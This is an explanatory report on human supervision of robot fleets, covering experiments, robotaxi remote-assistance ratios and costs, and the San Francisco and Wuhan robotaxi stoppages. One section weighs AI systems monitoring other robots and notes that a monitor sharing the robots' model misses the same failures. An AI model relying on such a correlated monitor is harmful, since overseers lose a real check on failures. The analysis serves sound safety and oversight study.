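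Both commanders had helped build the system and had worked on the project for four years. The markers were also easy for the robots to recognise, so the commanders dealt with fewer false sightings than they might in a real town. Adams and colleagues report workload, commands and blocked vehicles, but not how often the swarm missed something it should have found. The study is good evidence that an expert can direct about a hundred highly autonomous robots without constant strain, but much weaker evidence about how well a newly hired operator would catch the robots' mistakes.

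### Learning which robot a person would help

The OFFSET commanders still had to decide where to look, but software can take over part of that decision. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict which robot an operator would choose to help if she had time to look at them all.

1. The operator steers one robot, and the software learns to imitate her. The robots use this imperfect imitation when they are on their own.
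2. She looks after four robots and switches between them as she likes, while the software records her choices.
3. A neural network learns a score φ(s) for each robot's situation s, so that the scores explain those choices as well as possible.
4. When she has twelve robots, the software regularly switches her to the one with the highest score.

The model assumes that she chooses robot i with probability

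P(i) = e^φ(sᵢ) / (sum of e^φ(sⱼ) over all the robots j)

If four robots score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the supervisor would choose them with probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Training raises the scores of the robots she chose relative to the scores of those she did not choose.

Comparing the robots is important because an operator may ignore a robot near a hazard when another is in worse trouble. A simple classifier would learn from this that the first robot didn't need help. With a simulated operator and twelve robots, the comparative model picked the right robot 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the classifier.

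Twelve people then tried the method in a video-game maze, and their teams of robots did significantly better with it than without it. An earlier version only highlighted the suggested robot, but this confused people, who preferred the software to switch them to that robot automatically. In a small test with real hardware, one of the researchers supervised three wheeled robots for a minute at a time, and the method helped too.

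A model that copies an operator's choices also copies her mistakes. If she never noticed a certain kind of trouble while supervising four robots, the model won't learn to direct her to it when she supervises twelve. It also scores each robot separately, so it could miss two carts that are blocking each other if each looks fine alone. All the robots in the study ran the same software. A hospital would have to make the scores for a hovering drone and a stopped cart comparable, although the consequences of ignoring them are very different.

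### Ranking robots and learning from the help

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended the problem to several supervisors and let the whole fleet learn from each intervention. At every step, the software does the following:

1. It gives each robot a priority.
2. It leaves a person with her current robot until a minimum time has passed, so that she doesn't keep jumping between robots.
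3. It sends each free person to the unassisted robot with the highest priority.
4. It records what people do when they steer, and retrains the software that all the robots share.

In the best-performing version, human help goes first to stuck robots, then to robots with high uncertainty about what to do, then to robots that are likely to get stuck. The software measures uncertainty by training several networks on different parts of the data and checking how much their proposed actions disagree. Early on, though, the method leaves stuck robots where they are, because the fleet learns more from a person steering a working robot than from a person resetting a stuck one.

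Hoque and colleagues judged the methods by "return on human effort". For N robots and M supervisors, this is

return = (M/N) × completed tasks / (1 + human time)

with human time measured in hundreds of steps. Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 5,000 tasks using 20,000 steps of human time. The return is 0.1 × 5,000/201, or about 2.5. Completing the same tasks with half the help would give about 5.

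In simulations where ten computer programs supervised 100 robots, the new method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. When two people supervised four real robot arms pushing cubes, the advantage was small. One likely reason is that people solve the same problem in different ways. If people push the cube left first in some demonstrations and up first in others, the networks' outputs differ even though either push would work, and the robot asks for help it doesn't need.

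The simulated supervisors also understood every situation perfectly and switched between robots instantly, which removed the delays that Cummings and Mitchell found so harmful. The 8.8 therefore reflects how requests were sorted and what was learned from the answers, and provides little evidence about human attention.

The measure suits some fleets better than others. It counts completed tasks, so an idle warehouse arm and a car stuck in a junction lower it equally if they lose the same amount of work. But a robotaxi company couldn't leave stuck cars in the road while its staff taught the others.

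Both methods predate the robot models tested in 2026, but their central idea still applies to newer robots because somebody has to decide which request to answer first. However, a VLA may fail in ways that neither its own uncertainty nor an operator's past choices reveal.

### Six pilots and fifteen drones

A more recent experiment by Xu and colleagues tested how supervisors' awareness changes as a fleet grows. Six experienced drone pilots wore mixed-reality headsets showing a miniature city with the drones, their routes and the walls left to inspect. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute missions. The drones flew themselves but sometimes lost satellite positioning and needed help.

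The researchers froze the simulation and hid the display three times in each mission to ask questions. They asked about progress, such as which building the drones would finish next, and about the drones themselves, such as how many had stopped and why.

| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Total covered, out of 532 | about 198 | about 382 | about 482 |
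| Awareness of progress, 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status, 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload, 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

The upper end of the five to ten drones that Xu and colleagues consider manageable looks optimistic. Nearly all the loss of awareness about the drones' status happened between five and ten drones, while output per drone hardly changed. A manager who looked only at inspected walls would miss that a pilot with ten drones knew much less about which ones were in trouble.

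The drop in output at fifteen drones is harder to interpret. By then the fleet had covered about 90% of the inspection points, so some drones may have been running out of useful work. With only six pilots, the averages are also rough.

With five drones, the pilots had time to improve routes, but with fifteen, several left the drones on autopilot and dealt mainly with alarms. One pilot called five comfortable and said he would try fifteen only in a simulator. Some pilots wanted to command the drones in groups, with one group for each building, which would make their work more like that of the OFFSET commanders.

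An early version of the display automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, but pilots complained that they lost track of the rest of the mission. The participants in *Scaled Autonomy* had preferred automatic switching, but they only had to steer one robot at a time. A supervisor responsible for the whole fleet may need a less intrusive prompt.

### Sharing a fleet between operators

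On the last day of OFFSET, two commanders split the town into east and west. Sensors recorded the workload of only one of them. That commander stayed below the overload threshold throughout and said that sharing had made the work easier. The other, who also handled the mission plan, said that sharing had made the work harder because he had to explain what he was doing and work out which of them had caused something near the boundary.

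Another approach lets everybody control every robot. In a simulated search, pairs of people shared 24 robots and looked at the same screens. This resembles the single queue in the earlier calculations, but those calculations left out the time two people spend making sure they aren't both helping the same robot. Dividing the robots by area reduces that work but brings back the longer waits of separate queues.

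### Quiet hours and misplaced trust

Xu and colleagues describe two dangers of supervising automated machines. People who have little to do can lose track of what is happening and respond badly when they have to step in, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They can also think a machine is in one mode when it is in another, and be surprised by what it does.

These trials provide little evidence about the first danger because they kept people busy. The OFFSET commanders never fell into the underload range, and the drone pilots worked for only seven minutes at a time. An operator in a commercial control room might watch 40 carts work perfectly for three hours before one starts carrying medicine to the wrong ward. Such quiet hours become more common as robots improve. Adams hopes for robots that can go more than ten minutes without needing a person, which would reduce the supervisor's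 workload but also give them fewer reasons to look.

Long shifts also cause fatigue. The OFFSET shifts lasted up to three and a half hours. On 16 November, the commander's rating of his own fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 in two hours, and he later said that by the end of the longest shifts he couldn't have stood for much longer. Sitting down would have helped, but none of these trials tested how people perform in the eighth hour of a shift or on their fiftieth day of work.

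People can also misjudge how much the software helps. In *Scaled Autonomy*, participants rated their success at 3.9 out of 7 with assistance and 2.3 without it. After they saw their actual scores, the ratings moved to 3.3 and 2.9, and the difference was no longer statistically significant, although the assistance did improve performance. A fleet operator who chose software by asking staff how well it worked could easily overrate it.

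*Fan-Out Revisited* argued that too little trust is also harmful. Even justified distrust takes up attention: the OFFSET commander was right not to rely on a dispatcher that mixed real and simulated drones, but choosing vehicles by hand left him little attention for anything else.

### Can another AI do the watching?

An AI supervisor could watch every robot continuously without getting tired. *Scaled Autonomy* shows that even a simple model can help people find familiar kinds of trouble. It is harder to find trouble that the robots don't recognise, such as the pharmacy arm placing vials beside the tray.

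In the earlier example of 400 robots with one retry per step, about 19 jobs an hour failed unnoticed. An AI supervisor that caught 90% of these failures would miss about two an hour. If it ran on the same model as the robots and misread the same scenes, it might catch only 20% and miss about 15. Its average accuracy wouldn't reveal the difference, because most jobs go well and both versions would judge those correctly.

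Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a model's confidence in its own work can't establish whether an action is safe, and that a second model often has the same training and blind spots. They cite nuclear plants, where identical copies of software share the same faults and the established defence is to use different designs. Their system lets learned models propose actions but leaves the decision to fixed rules and tested physical calculations. This works best where a reliable calculation exists, as for the path of a satellite, and would not help with the soft toy on the stove.

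False alarms limit AI supervisors too. If a supervisor as accurate as the AI grader in *ScaleEvals* (90.7%) checked 400 jobs an hour, it would get about 37 wrong, roughly twice the number of silent failures it was meant to find. Ten operators with 200 spare minutes an hour between them would still have time to check every flagged job, but most of the flags could be false, and people who see many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

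An AI supervisor can let one person watch more robots, but it adds less safety if it fails in the same situations as the robots. A hospital that stages harmless faults to test its robots could also count the faults that both the robot arm and the AI supervisor miss. If there are many, using a second model from another maker may not reduce the number much. A scale under the tray would be cheaper, and it would detect a missing vial even if both models misread the image.

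## Robot fleets in ordinary service: staffing and cost

Commercial fleets run day and night for years, so researchers could learn things from their staffing records that they can't learn from short experiments, but companies publish very little of this data. For robotaxis, the public figures come mostly from earnings calls, company posts, and letters that seven US companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026, after he asked who assists their vehicles remotely. The letters vary in detail. For example, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes the shifts of the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks but omits how many there are.

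### The disclosed ratios

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. WeRide (2026) told investors in March, while discussing China, that each remote assistant now handled forty cars, up from ten in 2024. Elektroniktidningen (2026), a Swedish trade paper drawing on an industry newsletter, gives a figure for the Chinese company Pony.ai and a much lower one for WeRide in Saudi Arabia.

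| Fleet | Cars per remote worker | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 43 | Outside calculation: cars in the fleet divided by agents on duty |
| WeRide, China | 40 | Company statement |
| Pony.ai | 20 | Trade press |
| WeRide, Saudi Arabia | 3 | Trade press |

Newer figures are incomplete. In *Pony AI Inc. Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), technology chief Tiancheng Lou said the ratio of vehicles to ground and remote staff had "improved significantly", but gave no number. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that Waymo's fleet had grown to more than 3,800 cars, and Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026) puts it at between 4,000 and 4,500 by October. Neither article gives a newer count of agents, so Waymo's ratio may have risen or fallen since February.

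A company's staffing ratio in its best market can greatly understate the staff it needs elsewhere. WeRide has more than 800 robotaxis in China, which need about 20 remote assistants at one per 40 cars. At the Saudi ratio of one per three cars, 60 robotaxis would need another 20.

A company may run few cars per remote operator because it is cautious in a new city or because the local permit requires more staff, so a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that its cars are worse. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars before loosening the rule, according to a newsletter reposted in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026).

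### Who and what the ratio counts

Waymo has 70 agents on duty at a time. Keeping 70 positions filled around the clock takes 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, or 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. Jalopnik's statement that Waymo "employs only 70" agents therefore can't be right. If all employed agents were counted, the ratio would be closer to one agent for every ten cars.

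The supervision ratio should also count only machines in service. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its cars drive more than four million driverless miles a week. If they average 15 to 20 mph, which is a guess, between 1,200 and 1,600 of them are moving at any moment, or 17 to 23 per agent. The true ratio is somewhat higher, since a car waiting at the kerb for a passenger is also in service, but probably well below 43.

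Companies also differ in what their remote staff do. Waymo's agents answer questions from a shared queue rather than watching particular cars. Some requests, such as checking whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty, take seconds. Others go to a US-based Event Response Team, which deals with collisions, towing and the police. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an incident in which a police officer, in communication with Waymo, needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and take the wheel. The incident lasted almost three minutes, and a few like it at once would occupy much of a small specialist team.

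Tesla's staff can go further. According to Tesla's letter, they may change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, teleoperate it. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that nobody had used it outside training. The newsletter Changing Lanes claims that WeRide and Baidu use teleoperation, although WeRide calls its system remote assistance. While someone is driving a car remotely, they are handling only that car, whatever the fleet's average ratio of staff to cars.

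The count of remote assistants may leave out some supervisors. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that its robotaxis had no safety monitor in the car. Futurism cites a report by Electrek that Tesla appeared to have drivers following the robotaxis in other cars instead. Each of these drivers would supervise one robotaxi but wouldn't be a remote assistant.

Working hours also vary. Aurora's remote specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo says it measures agents on correctness and speed. None of the letters states how often staff give wrong answers, or whether they do so more often late in a shift, a question the experiments also left unanswered.

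### How often the cars ask

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles request help and how often the answer changes what the vehicles do. All seven refused to say, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by his office. Tesla and Waymo called the information a trade secret. Futurism reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told Wired that companies keep quiet because disclosure would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are".

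The reposted newsletter draws the opposite conclusion from Waymo's figures, arguing that having 70 agents for 3,000 cars proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone.

Seventy people can attend to at most 70 cars at once, or about 4% to 6% of those moving, so Waymo can't be driving its fleet by remote control. But these figures barely narrow down how often requests occur, because that depends on how long each request takes. The table is based on the assumptions that agents are busy two-thirds of the time and that all 3,000 cars are in service.

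| Agent's time per request | Requests per hour, whole fleet | Each car asks about every |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 16,800 | 11 minutes |
| 30 seconds | 5,600 | 32 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 1,400 | 2 hours |

A car that needs help every 11 minutes is much less independent than one that needs it every two hours, yet both can have the same ratio. Cummings's criticism is therefore fair, although refusing to publish a number doesn't prove that the number is embarrassing.

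Waymo replies that the total number of requests would be misleading. Its cars often request confirmation even when they could proceed, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. That is a good reason not to judge the cars by the total, but Waymo could publish only the number of requests that agents answered and the share of those that changed the car's plan.

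Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. This suggests that its cars have learned to deal with what was the most common problem, but it doesn't show whether total requests fell. Even if they did, the remaining requests may be harder to answer.

### Advice that the software can reject

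Waymo describes its agents' answers as advice that the car can "use or reject". In one example, an agent suggests a route and the car delays taking it because a cyclist is about to cross. The car's ability to reject advice limits the harm that a tired, mistaken or malicious agent can do.

Markey's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation, which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

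The check works best when the car's software can detect the danger itself, as it could with the cyclist. It is weaker when the car requests help because the software can't interpret what the sensors detect. If the software can't determine whether a stop sign applies and an agent tells it to proceed, it may have no basis for rejecting the instruction, so the fleet still depends on agents answering correctly.

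Markey's report puts more weight on signal delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. The extra 100 milliseconds would matter if an agent were driving a car remotely at speed, but matters much less when an agent is advising a stopped car. A backlog of requests or a wrong answer is a greater danger, and the report has no figures for either.

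Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A regulator could obtain the confidential figures without publishing them.

### What supervision costs

If a supervisor costs w per hour and oversees r machines, supervision costs w/r per machine-hour. The table assumes, for illustration, that w is $30 and that the fleet has 3,000 machines, all in service. The last column shows how long the supervisors would need to answer every request if all the machines sent one at the same moment and each took two minutes to answer.

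| Ratio | Supervisors on duty | Cost per machine-hour | Time to answer every machine once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:3 | 1,000 | $10.00 | 6 minutes |
| 1:20 | 150 | $1.50 | 40 minutes |
| 1:43 | 70 | $0.70 | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 1:100 | 30 | $0.30 | 3 hours 20 minutes |

Changing the staffing ratio from 1:3 to 1:20 saves $8.50 per machine-hour. Going from 1:43 to 1:100 saves only 40 cents, because little cost is left to cut, and clearing the queue takes almost two hours longer. WeRide already calls its labour cost at 1:40 "marginal".

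At forty cents per machine per hour, supervising 3,000 machines running continuously still costs about $10.5 million a year, so a company has a reason to keep assigning more machines to each supervisor. It may also want a higher ratio to publicize. A Pony.ai executive quoted by Longport named the remote assistance ratio as one of the two keys to running driverless cars at scale. With fewer supervisors, the queue for help is longer, but this causes no problems on an ordinary day.

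How far a company should go depends on who pays for the queue. Suppose one surge a year makes every car ask a two-minute question at once. With r cars per supervisor, the average car waits about r minutes. If each hour of waiting causes $c of damage, the yearly cost per car is

262,800/r + c × r/60

where 262,800 is $30 times the 8,760 hours in a year. The cost is lowest when

r = √(15,768,000/c)

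A company that counts only lost fares and towing might estimate that a stopped car costs $100 per hour. Its best ratio is then about one supervisor to 400 cars, provided that ordinary requests are rare enough for so few staff to handle. If stopped cars block ambulances and buses, and each car costs everybody a total of $10,000 per hour, the best ratio is about one to 40. These figures are illustrative, but the company will choose too few supervisors unless the city charges for blocked roads.

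Waymo said in a post quoted by Stanford CIS that a San Francisco blackout caused a spike in requests and a backlog. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will call in more of them, pass requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. These measures help if the workload builds up slowly, but they help less in a sudden surge, when the cars are already on the road.

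### Depots, roadsides and the price of the car

Remote assistance is probably not the largest labour cost of a robotaxi. Jalopnik reports that each of Waymo's depots has about 70 workers. One handler, a contractor paid $29 an hour, parked and charged cars, collected their data and fixed technical faults, while other workers cleaned the cars. The account comes from an anonymous interview in *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), so the details may not apply to every depot.

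If a depot's 70 workers look after 300 cars, and each works 40 hours a week at $29 an hour, their wages come to about $1.61 per car-hour, more than twice the 70 cents for remote assistance. The 300 cars are an assumption, since Waymo doesn't publish the number per depot. The estimate leaves out mechanics, security staff and the people who recover stranded cars.

Better driving software reduces the number of questions, but the work of charging cars and cleaning up after passengers still grows with the fleet. Pony.ai tries to save ground labour by having its robotaxis find open charging spots in ordinary car parks, so that a small team can look after many cars.

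Salvador describes a 2024 cost model by George Washington University researchers in which robotaxis cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76% compared with ordinary taxis. Labour was still a significant expense, but costs depended most on how heavily the cars were used. When cars sit idle, every cost, including supervision, is spread over fewer hours of driving. If each Waymo agent has only 17 to 23 moving cars, remote assistance at $30 an hour per agent costs $1.30 to $1.80 per hour of driving, rather than 70 cents.

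At $30 an hour, keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock costs $352,800 a week, or 88 cents for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. That pays for 106 seconds of an agent's shift, including idle time. The actual cost is probably lower, because wages in the Philippines are lower than in the United States.

When each worker covers 43 cars, a car costs more than its staffing. Estimates for Waymo's newest model, the Ojai, range from $70,000 to $125,000, according to Understanding Robots' *How Waymo plans to grow its fleet and stay ahead of Tesla*. A $100,000 car that lasts five years costs about $2.28 an hour. Doubling the number of cars per worker from 43 to 86 would save about $15,000 per car over those five years. Going from 3 to 6 would save $219,000, more than twice the price of the car. A new robotaxi company therefore has a strong reason to increase the number of cars per worker, while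 a company already at 43 might save as much by buying cheaper cars.

### Drones

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 lets a remote pilot fly only one small drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. Without a waiver, supervision costs $30 per flight-hour at the illustrative wage, however good the software is, so a 15-minute delivery costs $7.50 in pilot time.

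Drone light shows in the United States use waivers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to put one pilot in charge of hundreds of aircraft. Their drones follow preset paths over ground the organisers can keep clear, so this ratio of pilots to drones doesn't apply to drones that choose their own routes above a city. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, that would allow one person to oversee several automated aircraft flying beyond the operator's sight. An operator planning such a fleet would need to check which parts of the rule have taken effect.

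The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian military units using swarm software from the company Swarmer typically sent out about three drones with a crew of three: a planner, a drone operator and a navigator. This ratio of one person per drone isn't directly comparable with OFFSET's one commander for a hundred robots, because it counts the whole crew, while the OFFSET figure counts only the commander.

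Better flight software could reduce such a crew, but someone still has to decide what to attack, and examining each target takes time. If a commander rushes that decision so that each person can supervise more drones, the crew will kill more people by mistake.

### Delivery robots and humanoids

A low supervision cost can come from low wages as well as from good software. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in 2019 that workers in Colombia guided Kiwi's pavement delivery robots by sending them new waypoints every five to ten seconds. Each worker handled up to three robots and earned less than $2 an hour. With three robots per worker, the cost was at most about 67 cents per robot-hour, almost the same as for one person supervising 43 robots at $30 an hour, though Kiwi's robots could do far less on their own. The example is old, but it is a reason to ask for the ratio and the wage separately.

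Humanoids still often need teleoperation. If each one needs a remote driver for 20% of its working time, one person can serve at most five, and remote driving costs at least $6 per robot-hour. A humanoid can safely wait for a driver while folding laundry, but not while carrying a pan of boiling water. When the robots can wait, their owner can keep the drivers busier than a robotaxi company could.

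When 1X opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it offered the robot for $499 a month and said its staff could operate it remotely for chores it hadn't learned. In a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern, a person operated NEO remotely throughout. If an operator cost $30 an hour, the whole monthly fee would pay for about 33 minutes of remote work a day.

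## Incident records: when a whole fleet stops at once

A company that assigns 43 cars to each remote worker depends on the cars not all needing help at once. In December 2025, a power cut hit San Francisco while hundreds of Waymo's cars were on the road, and their requests for help overwhelmed the staff. Three months later, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The San Francisco record is detailed because a state regulator asked questions and both the company and the city answered in writing. The Wuhan record consists mostly of brief police statements, passengers' accounts and unconfirmed reports.

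### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it can cross, and waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the police, the fire department and the city's emergency managers, gives the city's account. The table combines the two filings.

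| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:00 pm | Some traffic lights are dark, but Waymo's cars cross without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
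| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks it on the way |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo's hotline and ask it to move that car |
| 5:32 pm | A building fire is reported, and the city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls about a Waymo car blocking a fire crew's route |
| 5:53 pm | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service, and staff call again about the ambulance |
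| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck robotaxis than at any other time that day |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA doesn't say what happened to the patient. Stuck Waymo cars also blocked the city's public transport in seven reported incidents, one of which held up a vehicle for 41 minutes.

Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one employee stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Emergency operators were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, although most were unrelated to robotaxis.

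The hotline had failed before. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times on 8 June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### What the count of stops measures

Waymo's cars had 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area during those 11 hours. The commission defines one as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car then drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve it in the rest.

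Waymo argues that the total overstates its cars' effect on traffic. The total may include cars stuck in a jam or waiting behind another vehicle, and Waymo says nobody can be sure a car needed help without reviewing each case. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark lights, most crossings would have involved no such stop.

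But the total doesn't show how long the stops lasted. If each had lasted exactly two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a combined 53 hours; if they had averaged ten minutes, 266 hours. The count also leaves out a car that blocked an ambulance for 110 seconds.

SFMTA assumes that the cars needing retrieval, up to 64 of them, were the ones stuck for a long time. This could overcount obstructions, because some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way. It could also miss some, because a car that blocked a lane for 40 minutes before getting its answer would count among the 96% that drove on. To measure the obstruction, the city would need each stop's duration and location, which Waymo gives the commission confidentially.

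The sources also disagree on simpler facts. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, writes that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have mistaken a count of stops for a count of cars. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while SFMTA counts at least four in which they moved a robotaxi. SFMTA found 42 separate robotaxi incidents in its records for that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency.

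### How a cautious question blocked a junction

Asking for confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights are out is sensible for one car, because a wrong decision could cause a serious crash and the answer normally arrives quickly. Waymo says it introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

Suppose 600 cars each reach a junction with dark traffic lights every five minutes, or 120 arrivals a minute, and the agents can answer 40 requests a minute. If cars request help at one junction in ten, the agents get 12 requests a minute and almost no car waits. If cars request help at every second junction, the agents get 60, and at first the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. These numbers are invented, but a real fleet could likewise handle dark lights for hours and then suddenly fall behind. Waymo doesn't explain why requests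 surged at about 5 pm. The sun was setting, which may have made the cars less certain.

Some of the waiting cars also stood at the junctions that had prompted their requests, where they slowed other traffic. Slower traffic would have delayed any attempt to clear the cars, and could have created confusing scenes that led to more requests.

Robotaxis also blocked each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Smith points out that staff may have to free particular cars first. If five cars are in a line and an agent answers the third one's question, no car moves. An agent who sees each car separately may not know about the line. Smith suspects that the industry's methods for sorting and assigning requests are inadequate, which could make delays much longer than a staff shortage alone would.

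He also considered that the power cut might have disrupted the wireless network, or that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. Waymo later confirmed a backlog of requests, which supports the overload explanation but doesn't rule out that the other two contributed. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having problems.

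I would partly blame the cars' design, because a car that waits in a junction for an answer depends on someone to reply.

 

That dependence doesn't show under normal load. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't may be at Level 3 on the car industry's automation scale, below the Level 4 that companies claim. He has proposed a minimum standard for what counts as a safe place to stop.

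### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so that staff can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests. At a hearing of the city's supervisors on 2 March 2026, the company apologised and described more training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. According to SFCTA, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

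These changes should help in the next blackout. Marking a blackout region would help less after an earthquake that fills the streets with rubble, because the cars would need help with a different problem. The alert could in principle cover other problems, but as Waymo describes it, it responds only to requests about dark traffic lights.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking. The city asked the commission and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies on the plans, test the plans in joint exercises and share data on stops when asked.

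### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a statement early the next day, the police said nobody was injured and the likely cause was a "system failure", which they were still investigating.

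The figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic police officer in a news video, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The official statement did not include a number. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts the Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, so perhaps a tenth of it stopped. The rest may have been parked, kept working, or stopped without being counted.

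One passenger's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His journey, which normally takes about 20 minutes, lasted nearly two hours, according to Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. After half an hour, a recorded message in the car blamed a "network issue". Videos online showed other drivers running into the backs of stopped robotaxis.

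The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into fast traffic. A passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) used the emergency button and within seconds reached an employee, who told him to get out and offered a refund. In 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another said the system repeatedly cut off his emergency calls and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times. An overloaded call centre could explain both experiences.

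### Competing accounts of the cause

"System failure" is compatible with every explanation so far.

Several reports attribute the stoppage to the cars' connection to Baidu's cloud computers. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, states as fact that the cars lost this connection and stopped where they were, but gives no source. The recorded message fits this account, though a company may play the same message for any fault. Analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that either a communication problem or a software flaw had triggered a "safe stop".

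Carscoops (2026) relays a very different claim from an unnamed source that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. It reports that about 200 cars stopped. Nobody has publicly confirmed this.

| Possible cause | What might have limited the harm |
| --- | --- |
| The cars lost their link to the cloud | Cars that can reach a safe place without a link |
| An update or existing flaw affected their software | Sending updates to a few cars first, or running different software |
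| Engineers sent a harmful command | Trying each command on a few cars first |

An official finding would therefore be useful to every robotaxi company. On 2 April, an employee of Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities would publish their conclusions. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily reported on 5 September that Baidu still hadn't explained the cause or its repairs.

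### How China's regulators responded

Apollo Go suspended its service in Wuhan the day after the stoppage. Later in April, three national agencies told cities with robotaxis to review their safety and improve monitoring, and the government stopped issuing new licences. *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, attributes this to unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

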